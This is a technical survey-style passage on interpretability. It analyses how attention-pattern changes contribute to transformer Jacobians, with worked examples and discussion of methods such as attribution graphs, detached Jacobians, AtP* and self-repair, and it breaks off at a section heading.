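Several groups have computed the Jacobian of an entire transformer layer, which combines the residual stream, all the attention heads and the feed-forward network. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026), the largest such study, computed exact Jacobians on 1,000 text samples for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. For OLMo, it also used the random initial weights and a checkpoint from partway through training.

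In Llama's early layers, the directions a layer reads most strongly hardly overlap with those it writes most strongly, but in the late layers they overlap substantially. On a scale where 1 means complete overlap, the measured overlap rises from about 0.04 in layer 2 to 0.70 in layer 29. Most of this rise comes from the identity matrix that the residual stream contributes. With the identity subtracted, it stays below about 0.20 in every layer.

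They then multiplied the Jacobians of all the layers to see how many independent directions remain from the first layer to the last. In Llama, the effective rank of the product is 6.7, out of 4,096 dimensions. In OLMo, it falls from about 326 with random weights to about 42 after training, a factor of about eight, although the paper describes the reduction as two orders of magnitude.

Such a low effective rank need not come from the pattern term, even though the key part has rank one. A product of many matrices tends to lose effective rank. In the untrained OLMo, the last layer alone has an effective rank of about 4,006, compared with 326 for the full product. The value terms and the feed-forward layers can also favour a few directions.

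Fernando and Guitchounts also report that about 98% of the eigenvalues are complex, which they interpret as evidence that the layers rotate the vectors. A random real matrix of this size would have about 99% complex eigenvalues, so this count doesn't distinguish a trained layer from a random one, let alone the value term from the attention-pattern term.

The total Jacobian doesn't determine the sizes of its two terms. In one dimension with $W_{OV} = 1$, a block of 0.5 could come from an attention weight of 0.5 and no pattern term, or from a weight of 0.25 and a key part of 0.25. The two heads have identical Jacobians and therefore identical spectra. The study's Jacobians also leave out the effect of one token on another. They describe only how a token's vector affects the same token's vector in the next layer, so they correspond to the diagonal blocks.

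The same obstacle applies to Aubry and colleagues (2025), who, according to Fernando and Guitchounts, related the models' benchmark scores to the Jacobians of what each layer adds to the residual stream. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, come closer by computing separate Jacobians for attention, the feed-forward network, normalisation and the residual connection. They find that attention and the feed-forward network amplify small perturbations, while the other two counteract this. They propose that the nonlinear coupling between tokens in attention is a main cause of chaotic behaviour in language models. Amplification alone doesn't establish this, because a head with a fixed pattern can also amplify a perturbation.

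The Jacobians that Fernando and Guitchounts computed on both sides of each attention layer could still help to answer the question. Subtracting the identity and every head's value term ($A_{ii} W_{OV}$ times the Jacobian of the normalisation step) from the diagonal block would leave the heads' combined pattern term.

### Different kinds of head

Without such measurements, the scores of a trained head still limit what its ratio can be. Let $\bar{s}_i$ be the attention-weighted mean of a query's scores. In a head without rotary position encoding, $s_{ik} - \bar{s}_i = r_i^\top(x_k - \bar{x}_i)$. If $W_{OV}$ stretches the deviation $x_k - \bar{x}_i$ about as much as a random direction, the ratio of the key part to the value term in the Frobenius norm is

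$$\frac{\|r_i\|\,\|x_k - \bar{x}_i\|}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{|s_{ik} - \bar{s}_i|}{\sqrt{d}\;|\cos\theta_{ik}|},$$

where $\theta_{ik}$ is the angle between the key-reading direction and the deviation, and $\cos\theta_{ik}$ isn't zero. The ratio is smallest when the two are parallel, because the head then produces its differences in score with the shortest possible $r_i$.

Suppose that a head with $d = 768$ gives 90% of its attention to one of 1,000 tokens and spreads the rest evenly. The favoured token's score must then exceed each of the others by $\ln 8{,}991 \approx 9.1$. For each of the 999 other tokens, the ratio is at least 0.3, and it is about 8 if the key-reading direction is no better aligned with the deviation than a typical random direction. For the favoured token, the ratio is at least 0.03, and about 0.9 under the same condition, so its key part isn't necessarily small even at a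 weight of 90%. At 99.9%, its two figures fall to about 0.0005 and 0.014.

This separates two groups of heads that we might call focused. A head that almost always gives more than 99% of its attention to the previous token acts on that token mainly through the value term. The query part is also small, because *Echo* proves that the derivative with respect to the query vanishes as the softmax saturates. A head that gives its top token 80% or 90% of its attention and divides the rest among a few other tokens can have a substantial pattern term, particularly in the spectral norm.

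Some heads place most of their attention on the first token of the text. The value term is largest for that token, but the token's vector can't depend on anything later in the text. A later change can therefore affect the head's output only through the attending token and the tokens that receive little attention. For those low-attention tokens, the key part may exceed the value term, as in the saturated two-token head.

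Heads with diffuse attention can't be classified from their attention patterns alone. The scores may be nearly equal because $r_i$ is short, and then the key part is small for every source token. Or $r_i$ may be long but point in a direction along which the current sources happen to differ little, and then the key part can be large, as in the earlier example with a third coordinate. Two heads, one of each kind, can have the same attention pattern and the same $W_{OV}$, so we need $\|r_i\|$ to tell them apart.

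## What is lost when the attention pattern is held fixed?

Many methods for studying language models keep the value term and drop the pattern term by freezing the attention patterns at their values for one text. Each head is then linear, so its output is a sum of contributions. If a source vector is a sum of parts, $x_j = \sum_p c_p$, part $p$ contributes $A_{ij} W_{OV}\, c_p$ to the output at position $i$, whatever the other parts are. When the pattern can change, the effect of one part depends on the others, because they all influence the same attention weights.

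The linear description explains what a head copied from a token, but not why the head attended to that token or when it would attend to another. This simplification is harmless for some purposes, but not when the goal is to explain the head's choice of token.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model arrives at its next token on one prompt. Its nodes are features, directions in the model's vectors that often correspond to a concept a person would recognise. Its edges give each feature's contribution to later ones. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* builds such graphs for an 18-layer model. It first replaces the feed-forward layers with transcoders, networks that imitate those layers using only a few active features at a time.

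The attention heads stay in place with frozen patterns. Suppose a feature with direction $f$ has strength $a$ at token $j$, and a later feature at token $i$ reads the direction $g$. One head between them then contributes

$$a\, A_{ij}\; g^\top W_{OV} f,$$

which is the value term applied to the first feature and read out along the second. An edge sums these contributions over all heads, and over all chains of heads if the two features are several layers apart.

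Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, built similar graphs for GPT-2 small. They proved that the strength of the feature under study equals the sum of the contributions from the graph's starting nodes. Contributions can be added up this way only because the graph is linear. One feature they studied is active inside square brackets. In the text "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", an opening-bracket feature contributes 102.6% of the in-bracket feature's strength at "2" and 314.2% at "3". Negative contributions, mostly from a closing-bracket feature, cancel the excess.

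### Reproducing an output exactly

Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, uses the detach operation to freeze every nonlinear part of a model: the attention patterns, the divisors in the normalisation layers, and the nonlinear factors in the feed-forward layers. The derivative that remains, which Golden calls the "detached Jacobian", consists of one matrix for each input token. Multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and adding up the results gives the vector from which the model predicts the next token.

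In 64-bit arithmetic, the reconstruction had a relative error of about $10^{-14}$. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), reports errors of about $10^{-6}$ in 32-bit and $10^{-3}$ in 16-bit. The error shrinks as precision increases, so it is essentially rounding error. The result holds for models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, among others.

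A linear map can reproduce a function's output at a point without predicting how that output changes with the input. For example, if we freeze the first factor of $f(x) = x \cdot x$ at $x = 3$, we get the linear map $3x$, which reproduces $f(3) = 9$ exactly but has a slope of 3, while the true slope is 6. At $x = 3.1$, the frozen map gives 9.3 and the tangent line gives 9.6, while the true value is 9.61. However, multiplying the true slope by the input gives $6 \times 3 = 18$ instead of the output, 9.

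The same thing happens in the original two-token head. The frozen pattern reproduces its output at token 2 as $\tfrac14 x_1 + \tfrac34 x_2 = (0.25,\ 0.75)^\top$. With the full Jacobian blocks, we get

$$J_{21}\, x_1 + J_{22}\, x_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -0.162 \\ 1.162 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This is the rate at which the output changes if we lengthen both token vectors by the same factor. Lengthening them makes the scores more extreme, so attention moves towards token 2, and the pattern term adds $(-0.412,\ 0.412)^\top$ to the frozen head's output.

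Golden makes this comparison for whole models on the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the". The detached Jacobian reproduces the output vector, while the ordinary Jacobian gives a very different one. The ordinary Jacobian is meant to predict small changes, so this mismatch isn't a defect. The size of the mismatch also doesn't measure the pattern term, because the Jacobian of RMSNorm removes almost all of a vector's own direction, which causes a mismatch on its own.

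An exact reconstruction at one input also barely constrains the matrix. For any nonzero input $x$ and output $y$, the matrix $y x^\top / \|x\|^2$ turns $x$ into $y$ exactly, and we can write it down without knowing anything about the model. The reason to use the detached Jacobian is that it is built from the model's own weights and attention patterns. The tiny reconstruction error confirms that the code froze the right quantities, but it doesn't show what the model would do on another input.

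Golden writes that the detached Jacobian is accurate only at the input where it was computed and changes drastically a short distance away. The later version therefore calls the map "pointwise linear", which is a better name than "locally linear". Golden considers the restriction less serious for language models, because their inputs are always embeddings of actual tokens, never points between them. But replacing one token with another is a large move in embedding space, so this does not make the detached Jacobian any more reliable for predicting the effect of the replacement.

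This also affects how to interpret the detached Jacobian's singular vectors. Golden finds that a few of them account for most of the map, and that in the later layers many correspond to recognisable words, such as "bridge" and "highway" for the prompt above. These vectors describe content that reached the output along the routes the model used on that prompt. As in a single head, a direction with no gain in the frozen map can still change the output by changing the routes.

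### Theory with constant attention weights

Freezing also simplifies proofs. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, study how strongly a model's final vector for the last token depends on each input token. They treat the attention weights as independent of the input and replace the effect of each normalisation layer with a constant. The derivative is then at most a constant times a sum over paths. A path leads from the input token up through the layers to the last token, and at each layer it either stays at its position or moves to a later one. Its weight is the product of the weights of its steps, where a step from token $k$ to token $i$ has weight

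$$\frac{A_{ik}}{\beta} + \delta_{ik}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the normalisation constant, and $\delta_{ik}$ comes from the residual stream.

Early tokens have many paths to the last position, while the last token has only one. Barbero and colleagues connect this with "over-squashing", a loss of sensitivity first studied in neural networks on graphs. As motivation, they asked Gemini 1.5 to copy a digit from a long string of ones with a single zero at one end. Copying the zero was much harder when it came last, and the model already failed at 300 digits.

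Hankemeier and Schilling point out in *Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention* that the analysis by Barbero and colleagues covers only the value and residual parts of the Jacobian. Barbero and colleagues had already said that their assumptions aren't strictly necessary, and that without them the sensitivity to a token would still depend on its position and on the attention weights.

The exact split largely supports them. The key part shares the factor $A_{ik}$ with the value term, and normalisation bounds its other factors. We can therefore keep the sum over paths if we increase the step weights, possibly by a lot. In the two-token head, the gain of the block for token 1 is 0.25 when frozen and up to 0.325 in full.

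Their limiting case is less secure. Under further assumptions, they show that the output of an infinitely deep model depends only on the first token. In the frozen model, this happens because the first token attends only to itself, so staying at the first position has a higher weight than staying at any other. In a very deep model, the paths that stay there longest dominate. But the first token has no pattern term, while every later token can have a query part that adds to its own weight for staying in place. With the query parts included, the bound no longer singles out the first token. Barbero and colleagues describe the limit as a degenerate case that many mechanisms prevent.

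A derivative that holds the attention pattern fixed also can't explain why the attention weights have the values they do. In the copying task, a hint that the answer isn't necessarily a 1 helped Gemini considerably. If the hint worked by making the model attend more to the last digit, it changed the attention pattern. The path sum can describe the model before and after such a change, but it can't explain how the hint changed the pattern.

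(Their other main theorem, that the final vectors for some pairs of sequences become indistinguishable as the sequences grow, doesn't freeze the pattern. It compares the softmax weights of the two sequences directly.)

### "Aunt Sally" and the missing reason

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), who had used frozen patterns themselves, write in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that for many prompts the missing query-key information "renders attribution graphs useless". For example, they gave Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku a short text that mentions visits to "Aunt Sally" and breaks off in the next sentence, right after a second "Aunt". The model's next word is "Sally". The original attribution graph has a strong edge from the "Sally" features on the earlier token to the output "Sally". This edge shows that the model said "Sally" because it attended to the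 earlier "Sally", but the graph doesn't show why it attended to that token instead of another.

To recover the reason, Kamath and colleagues go back to the attention score, which is simpler than the weight because it has no softmax. They use sparse autoencoders, networks that approximate a vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Suppose the attending token is $x_i = \sum_p a_p f_p$ and the source is $x_j = \sum_q b_q g_q$, where $a_p$ and $b_q$ are the strengths of the features $f_p$ and $g_q$. Multiplying out the score gives

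$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_{p,q} a_p\, b_q\; f_p^\top W_{QK}\, g_q.$$

Each term in the sum pairs one feature of the attending token with one feature of the source token. The sum is exact because it includes extra terms for the biases and for the part of each vector that the autoencoder does not reconstruct. Franco and Crovella split the same score along singular vectors, but here the directions come from the model's activations and have labels.

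With the query and the normalisation divisor fixed, the score is linear in the source vector, so removing feature $g_q$ from the source lowers the score by exactly the sum of that feature's terms, however large they are.

For "Aunt Sally", the largest terms suggested that the relevant heads combine two rules, attending to any name and attending especially to names of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues selected about 3% to 10% of the model's heads and removed the "name of aunt/uncle" feature from the "Sally" token, but only where those heads computed their scores. The heads could still copy the same content from "Sally", but the model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic names for an aunt. A method that freezes attention patterns would have predicted no effect, because the values had not changed.

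Ge and colleagues had used a similar two-step procedure a year earlier. They traced the content through frozen attention patterns, then split the important attention scores into pairs of features. In their example, a text mentions "WebM" twice, and the model must predict the second "M" after "Web". The head attends from the second "Web" to the first "M" mainly because a "Web" feature in the query matches a feature at the first "M" that means "the previous token was Web".

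Kamath and colleagues also needed to know which heads carry an edge. The number of possible chains of heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. They therefore place features in the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge passes through at most one attention layer, and record each head's share of the edge. This placement makes the edges through the feed-forward layers nonlinear.

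A score is still not an attention weight. Kamath and colleagues point out that a head may attend to one token mainly because something lowers the scores of the others, and they have no automatic way to find such cases. Comparing two sources helps, because

$$\log \frac{A_{ij}}{A_{il}} = s_{ij} - s_{il}.$$

The right-hand side splits into the same kind of terms, without those that raise both scores equally. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this competition between scores by attributing the softmax weight instead of the score. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University takes another approach and gives attention its own nodes in the graph. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B.

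### Interventions with frozen and free patterns

We can measure how much an intervention's effect depends on changes in the attention patterns by running the intervention twice, once normally and once with the patterns held fixed at their values from the unaltered run. If the effect disappears in the second run, it depended on the change in the patterns. We can also do the reverse, using the altered patterns in an otherwise unaltered run to test whether they are enough to produce the effect.

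*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) does both in looped transformers, which pass their vectors through the same layers several times. The intervention is steering, which here means applying a fitted map to the model's internal state to change what it computes. On 256 requests that involve eight hops through a graph, steering raised the number that the language model Ouro answered correctly from zero to nearly all.

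| Run of Ouro | Correct answers out of 256 |
|---|---|
| No steering | 0 |
| Full steering | 251 |
| Steering, but with the patterns of the unsteered run | 0 |
| No steering, but with the patterns of the steered run | 248 |
| Only the values patched | 0 |

The steering effect in this task thus depends entirely on the patterns, so a linear description with frozen patterns would miss all of it. Values still matter in the fourth run because each run computes its own, so the imported patterns change what the model writes in one loop and reads in the next.

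The result was weaker in a second group of looped models, where importing the steered patterns raised average accuracy on one-hop requests from 39.2% to 61.6%. In one of these models, importing the pattern of a single head raised accuracy from 68.3% to 89.4%, and importing the patterns of all four heads raised it to 93.8%.

*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) applies the same two tests to a change in an earlier attention layer. It copies that layer's output from a run on a persuasive prompt into a run on an anonymized one, then either freezes or replays the patterns of a few later heads that are important for the answer. These patterns accounted for a substantial part of the effect, but not all. In *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), by contrast, freezing the patterns changed a steering vector's effect little, but freezing the values weakened it considerably.

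Freezing attention patterns can also make an effect larger. In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, Kamath and colleagues needed fewer than half as many heads to produce the same effect when they froze the patterns of all the heads they weren't steering. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", later heads normally compensate by attending to it. An experiment with frozen patterns can therefore overstate how much the model depends on a particular head.

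A further use of freezing is to check whether an intervention works by the route the experimenter intended. Researchers often replace only the part of a token's vector that lies along one learned direction $d$, using the value from another run. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) shows that this can move attention even when replacing the whole vector wouldn't. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two vectors, and let $d$ have length one. To first order, replacing the whole vector changes the score by $r_i^\top \Delta$, while replacing the part along $d$ changes it by

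$$(r_i^\top d)(d^\top \Delta) \;\le\; \tfrac12 \big( r_i^\top \Delta + \|r_i\|\,\|\Delta\| \big).$$

If $\Delta$ is perpendicular to the key-reading direction $r_i$, the full replacement does not change the attention score. But replacing only the component along a direction $d$ halfway between $\Delta$ and $r_i$ can raise the score by $\tfrac12 \|r_i\|\,\|\Delta\|$. A search for the most effective direction may pick such a $d$, and the researcher may then conclude that the token's content along $d$ matters, even though the intervention mainly increased attention to the token. Repeating the intervention with frozen attention weights distinguishes the two explanations.

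### When freezing is justified

Suppose we add the same vector $\lambda r$ to every normalised vector that a head without rotary encoding reads. As we saw, shifting only the sources leaves the pattern unchanged. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) proves that the attention weights can change only through the score term $\lambda\, r^\top W_{QK}\, x_j / \sqrt{d_h}$, which is the scaled dot product of the change in the query with the original key. If this term is equal for all sources, for instance because $W_Q r$ is orthogonal to every key, the frozen head gives the exact response for any $\lambda$.

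Freezing the attention pattern is also reasonable when the pattern hardly depends on what we intend to vary. This is true of a head that always attends to the previous token, and of a strongly saturated head as long as the changes are small. If we only want to know where the content of one particular output came from, the frozen description is exact for that run. It is only a prediction of what would have happened with a different word in the prompt.

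That prediction fails badly for heads that check for a match, because the attention pattern carries the result of the comparison. Kamath and colleagues found such heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku with the prompt "Answer with yes or no. The color of a banana is yellow?" The model answers "Yes", or "No" if "yellow" is replaced with "red". They had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. The features behind both answers received strong inputs from the "banana" token, and the differences between those inputs didn't explain the different answers.

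The difference lay in which heads carried the inputs. One group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and writes features for a plausible statement. A second group attends to "banana" when they don't fit, and writes features for a discordant statement. When Kamath and colleagues strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one in the queries of these heads, the first group attended less to "banana", the second attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to check sums, since they respond differently to "18+5=23?" and "18+6=23?".

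In the Jacobian, the colour word is the attending token. With the pattern frozen, a change to its vector can affect these heads' output at that position only through the word's attention to itself, $A_{ii} W_{OV}$. The comparison with "banana" is in the query part, which freezing removes. A frozen graph therefore traces both answers back to "banana" and shows almost no contribution from the colour in these heads, although the colour is the only word that differs between the two prompts.

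## When does the first-order split stop describing a real change?

Replacing "yellow" with "red" in a prompt moves a token's vector a long way, whereas the Jacobian describes only small changes. An exact split exists for changes of any size, but it has three pieces instead of two.

### The exact split for a finite change

Suppose that each source vector $x_j$ changes by $\delta_j$ and that the attention weights go from $A_{ij}$ to $A'_{ij}$. Subtracting the old output from the new one gives

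$$\Delta h_i = \underbrace{\sum_j A_{ij} W_{OV}\,\delta_j}_{\text{value piece}} + \underbrace{\sum_j (A'_{ij} - A_{ij})\, W_{OV}\,x_j}_{\text{pattern piece}} + \underbrace{\sum_j (A'_{ij} - A_{ij})\, W_{OV}\,\delta_j}_{\text{interaction}}.$$

The value piece is the effect of changing the values while keeping the old pattern, and the pattern piece is the effect of changing the pattern while keeping the old values. The interaction is the change in the pattern times the change in the values, like the leftover 0.002 in the "lamp" example.

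The value piece exactly equals the value term applied to the change, no matter how large the change is, so all the error in the first-order description comes from the other two pieces.

In the two-token head with $W_{OV} = I$ and $W_{QK} = \ln 3 \cdot I$, let token 1 move from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$. Its score rises from 0 to $\ln 3$, equal to token 2's score for itself, so the attention weights go from $1/4$ and $3/4$ to $1/2$ each. The output goes from $(0.25,\ 0.75)$ to $(0.5,\ 1)$.

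| Piece | Actual change | Jacobian's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Value piece | $(0,\ 0.25)$ | $(0,\ 0.25)$ |
| Pattern piece | $(0.25,\ -0.25)$ | $(0.206,\ -0.206)$ |
| Interaction | $(0,\ 0.25)$ | none |
| Total | $(0.25,\ 0.25)$ | $(0.206,\ 0.044)$ |

The Jacobian understates the pattern piece by 18% and leaves out the interaction. On the second axis, the actual value and pattern pieces cancel, so the increase there equals the interaction.

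*Exact Finite Attention Responses From RoPE Derivatives* (2026) derives the same three pieces for arbitrary edits to the keys and values, and shows that for small edits the interaction grows with the square of the edit's size. If only one source $k$ changes, the interaction's leading term is $A_{ik}(1 - A_{ik})\,(r_i^\top \delta)\, W_{OV}\,\delta$, which is $(0,\ 0.206)$ here. Adding this to the exact value and pattern pieces gives $(0.25,\ 0.206)$, much closer to the actual change than the Jacobian's prediction.

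A method that splits the whole change between the values and the pattern has to divide the interaction by some convention. If we change the values first and the pattern second, the values get $(0,\ 0.25)$ and the pattern gets $(0.25,\ 0)$. In the reverse order, the values get $(0,\ 0.5)$ and the pattern gets $(0.25,\ -0.25)$. *DeltaTrace* (2026), which attributes the difference between two runs of a model to its inputs, averages the two orders. This is equivalent to multiplying the change in values by the average of the old and new attention weights, and the change in weights by the average of the old and new values. The values then get $(0,\ 0.375)$ and the pattern gets $(0.25,\ -0.125)$.

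### How a saturated head switches

The pattern piece is not proportional to the change because the softmax is curved. If token $k$ is a source but not the attending token, a change of $\Delta s$ in its score gives it the new weight

$$A'_{ik} = \frac{A_{ik}\, e^{\Delta s}}{1 - A_{ik} + A_{ik}\, e^{\Delta s}}.$$

The new weight $A'_{ik}$ is an S-shaped function of $\Delta s$, steepest where the weight is one half and nearly flat where it is close to 0 or 1. The weights on the other sources keep their proportions to each other, so the pattern piece is $(A'_{ik} - A_{ik})\, W_{OV}(x_k - \bar{x}_{i \setminus k})$, where $\bar{x}_{i \setminus k}$ is again the weighted mean of the other sources. This lies along the same line as the key part, so for a change to one source, the Jacobian's estimate of the pattern piece is wrong only in length.

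The length can be very wrong in a saturated head. With $W_{QK} = \ln 99 \cdot I$, token 2 gives 1% of its attention to token 1 and 99% to itself. The table shows what happens as token 1 moves from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 2)$.

| Second coordinate of token 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual weight on token 1 | 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| Weight predicted by the derivative at 0 | 1% | 3.3% | 5.5% | 7.8% | 10.1% |

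By the end, the head's attention has moved almost completely from token 2 to token 1. The output has changed by $(0.98,\ 1.00)$, while the Jacobian predicts a change of $(0.091,\ -0.071)$.

A small weight $\alpha$ reaches one half when its score rises by $\ln((1 - \alpha)/\alpha)$. *Whose Effect Is It?* gives a similar figure, $\log(1/\alpha)$. The required rise is 4.6 for a weight of 1% and 9.2 for a weight of 0.01%. The smaller weight responds about a hundred times less to a small change in score, but the rise it needs to reach one half is only twice as large.

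A tiny pattern term doesn't mean that a token's vector has to move far before the head switches. The shortest change to a source's vector that closes a score gap $g$ has length $g/\|r_i\|$. Multiplying $W_{QK}$ by a constant multiplies both $g$ and $r_i$, so the length stays the same. In the two-token head, the two sources tie when token 1 reaches $(1, 1)$, whether $W_{QK}$ is $\ln 3 \cdot I$ or $\ln 99 \cdot I$.

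The derivative can also overestimate a change. At the tie in the saturated head, it predicts that moving token 1 by another unit will raise the weight by 115 percentage points, but the actual increase is 49. In general, the first-order prediction is too small for moderate changes that bring a weight closer to one half, and too large for changes that move it further from one half.

### Circuit collapse

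In 2024, Menary and colleagues studied this switching as a possible side effect of normalisation. The shared divisor described earlier makes a token's features interfere with each other, and the researchers model this interference as random noise on the lengths of the queries, keys and values.

Small noise on the queries or keys hardly affects a saturated head, but larger noise can reverse the order of the top two scores, and attention then jumps to a different token. This has been called "circuit collapse", because a circuit (a group of components that carry out a task together) then receives information from the wrong token.

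Noise on the query's length alone can't cause a collapse, since it multiplies all the scores by the same positive factor, but noise on the keys can. Suppose that all keys have about the same length and the attended key points along the query. A competing key at a small angle $\theta$ to the query gets the higher score if noise increases its length by a percentage that exceeds the attended key's by about $\theta^2/2$. For a difference of 10 percentage points, the competing key has to lie within about 25 degrees of the query.

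The experiments used a small transformer trained on addition problems. Artificial noise of 11% on the lengths of queries and keys caused 1% of the saturated attention distributions to collapse. Two variants of the model reached the same rate at 7.5% and 5.5% noise. In the main model, 90% of the attended token vectors had lengths within about 20% of the median for their head. This limits the interference that normalisation could cause, but not to below the noise level at which collapses begin.

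The model was more sensitive to other effects of noise than to collapse. Adding 1% noise to queries, keys and values in every layer lowered the accuracy per token by at least 10%. When Menary and colleagues added noise only to queries and keys, the model tolerated a few percent in heads that gave at least 95% of their attention to one token. Most of the loss came from heads whose top weight was below 70%. This fits the derivative, which is largest when attention is divided, but they note that the less focused heads may simply be more common or more important to the model. They did not measure natural interference between features, so the experiments measure how much noise would cause a collapse, but not how often one happens.

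### Plateaus between two inputs

If we move a token's vector gradually, a saturated head produces a plateau, then a sudden change, then another plateau, as in the table above. Whole models can behave in the same way. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes regions in which small changes to a vector hardly affect the model's output, separated by boundaries where the output is highly sensitive. The regions become more distinct as training progresses and in larger models.

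Attention doesn't seem to cause these plateaus, at least in the one model tested. *Activation plateaus where and how they emerge*, a 2025 post, took pairs of texts that differ only in the last token and ran GPT-2 Large on a series of vectors between the two versions of that token. Some pairs produced clear plateaus. These barely changed when the output of every attention layer was replaced with its average over the series, which removes both the value piece and the pattern piece. They disappeared when the same was done to the feed-forward layers instead.

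This test switched the head by changing only the attending token. That changed the token's query, key and value, but left the keys and values of all earlier tokens the same. The test therefore gives little evidence about heads that switch because an earlier token has changed.

A large change doesn't have to switch any heads. *Whose Effect Is It?* replaced a token's whole vector with the one from another run, and 90% of the effect remained with the attention weights frozen.

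### Recomputing the softmax

The curvature of the softmax matters because researchers use derivatives to search for the important parts of a model. The direct method, activation patching, replaces one component's output with its value from another prompt and measures the effect, which takes a separate run for each component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neurons to test in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt, counting each neuron once per token position.

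Attribution patching uses a first-order approximation to estimate how changing each component's output affects the final result. It multiplies the change in the output by the derivative of the result with respect to that output, which takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together. Kramár and colleagues found that it often missed important queries and keys because the derivative of a saturated softmax is close to zero.

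Their remedy, part of a method called AtP\*, recomputes the attention weights with the new query or key and multiplies the actual change in the weights by the derivative with respect to the weights. For a single head, this gives the exact pattern piece, and only the rest of the network is still approximated linearly. If we change just the key of token 1 in the saturated two-token head, as if its vector had moved to $(1, 1)$, the ordinary derivative predicts a change of $(0.0455,\ -0.0455)$. Recomputing the softmax gives $(0.49,\ -0.49)$, which is exact because the values stay the same and so there is no interaction.

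Correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. In one test, Pythia-12B had to name the country a city is in, and the second prompt replaced Barcelona and Spain with Beijing and China. Many of the queries and keys that attribution patching missed had changed the attention weights substantially, and the correction recovered most of them. Kramár and colleagues compared only the ranking of the components, so these results don't show how accurately the method estimates the size of an effect.

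Another remedy is to use derivatives from more than one point. The Jacobian of the original two-token head, taken halfway between $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, predicts $(0.255,\ 0.239)$ for the whole move, close to the true $(0.25,\ 0.25)$. *Whose Effect Is It?* also reports good agreement for derivatives taken at the midpoint. A head that switches needs derivatives at more points. For the move to $(1, 2)$ in the saturated head, the midpoint lies on the steepest part of the curve, and the prediction is $(2.30,\ 1.00)$ instead of the true $(0.98,\ 1.00)$.

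Averaging the Jacobian over the path gives the exact change, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. It also divides the interaction between the two terms. For the move to $(1, 1)$ with $W_{QK} = \ln 3 \cdot I$, the value term contributes $(0,\ 0.369)$ and the pattern term $(0.25,\ -0.119)$, close to the division in *DeltaTrace*. A different path would generally give a different division.

In practice, one averages over a few points, which can fall mostly in flat regions. *EAP-GP* (2025) therefore replaces the straight path with one that adapts to the model's gradients. It reports more accurate results than earlier methods, although its results got worse with more than about five steps.

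### When several tokens carry the same content

Even a head with widely spread attention can have almost no pattern term if the tokens it attends to have similar values. When one of these tokens loses attention, the softmax moves most of that attention to the others, and the output hardly changes. Edin, Christensen and colleagues call this "attention self-repair" in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025).

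Let $z$ be one of the model's outputs, such as the score for the predicted word, and let $g_j = \partial z/\partial A_{ij}$ be its sensitivity to the weight on token $j$. Applying the softmax derivative gives

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial s_{ij}} = A_{ij} \sum_{k \neq j} A_{ik}\,(g_j - g_k).$$

Now call a token significant if its weight is above some threshold $\epsilon$, and suppose that $g_j$ is the same for all significant tokens. This holds if they have equal values. For a significant token $j$, the terms of the sum for the other significant tokens are then zero. The remaining terms have weights of at most $\epsilon$, so

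$$\left|\frac{\partial z}{\partial s_{ij}}\right| \le \epsilon\, A_{ij} \sum_{k\,:\,A_{ik} \le \epsilon} |g_j - g_k|.$$

The derivative gets closer to zero as the threshold for which the assumption holds gets smaller, even if $g_j$ is large for every significant token.

Suppose a head attends to three tokens with weights 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, and copies the numbers 1, 1 and 0 from them. Its output is 0.99. The derivative with respect to the first score is only $0.495 \times 0.01 \approx 0.005$. Excluding the first token from the softmax lowers the output to 0.980, because the second token takes over nearly all its weight. Excluding the second token instead has the same effect. But excluding both lowers the output to 0, a drop about fifty times the sum of the two separate drops.

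The derivative is accurate for a change to a single score, which has little effect. But it is misleading as a measure of whether the head's attention to these tokens matters. Recomputing the softmax for one key at a time, as AtP\* does, would give the same small effect. The problem is closely related to saturation, since the two tokens together hold 99% of the attention. But no single weight is above one half, so we would not find this head by looking for a dominant token.

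Edin and colleagues looked for self-repair in seven language models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They selected the attention distributions that contained one of the most important 1% of weights and had at least two weights above 0.01. They counted a distribution as a case of self-repair if the standard deviation of $g_j$ across those weights was less than 10% of the mean. Every input contained such cases, and the average number per input ranged from 65 to 1,200 depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

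The proof leads us to expect this gap, since the selection required nearly equal sensitivities. The counts are more informative, but they depend on the thresholds, which Edin and colleagues chose only to get a set of examples they could count. A model with 500 heads has 150,000 attention distributions on a 300-token text, so even 1,200 cases would be under 1% of the total, though they come from the most important distributions.

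### The 2025 gradient correction

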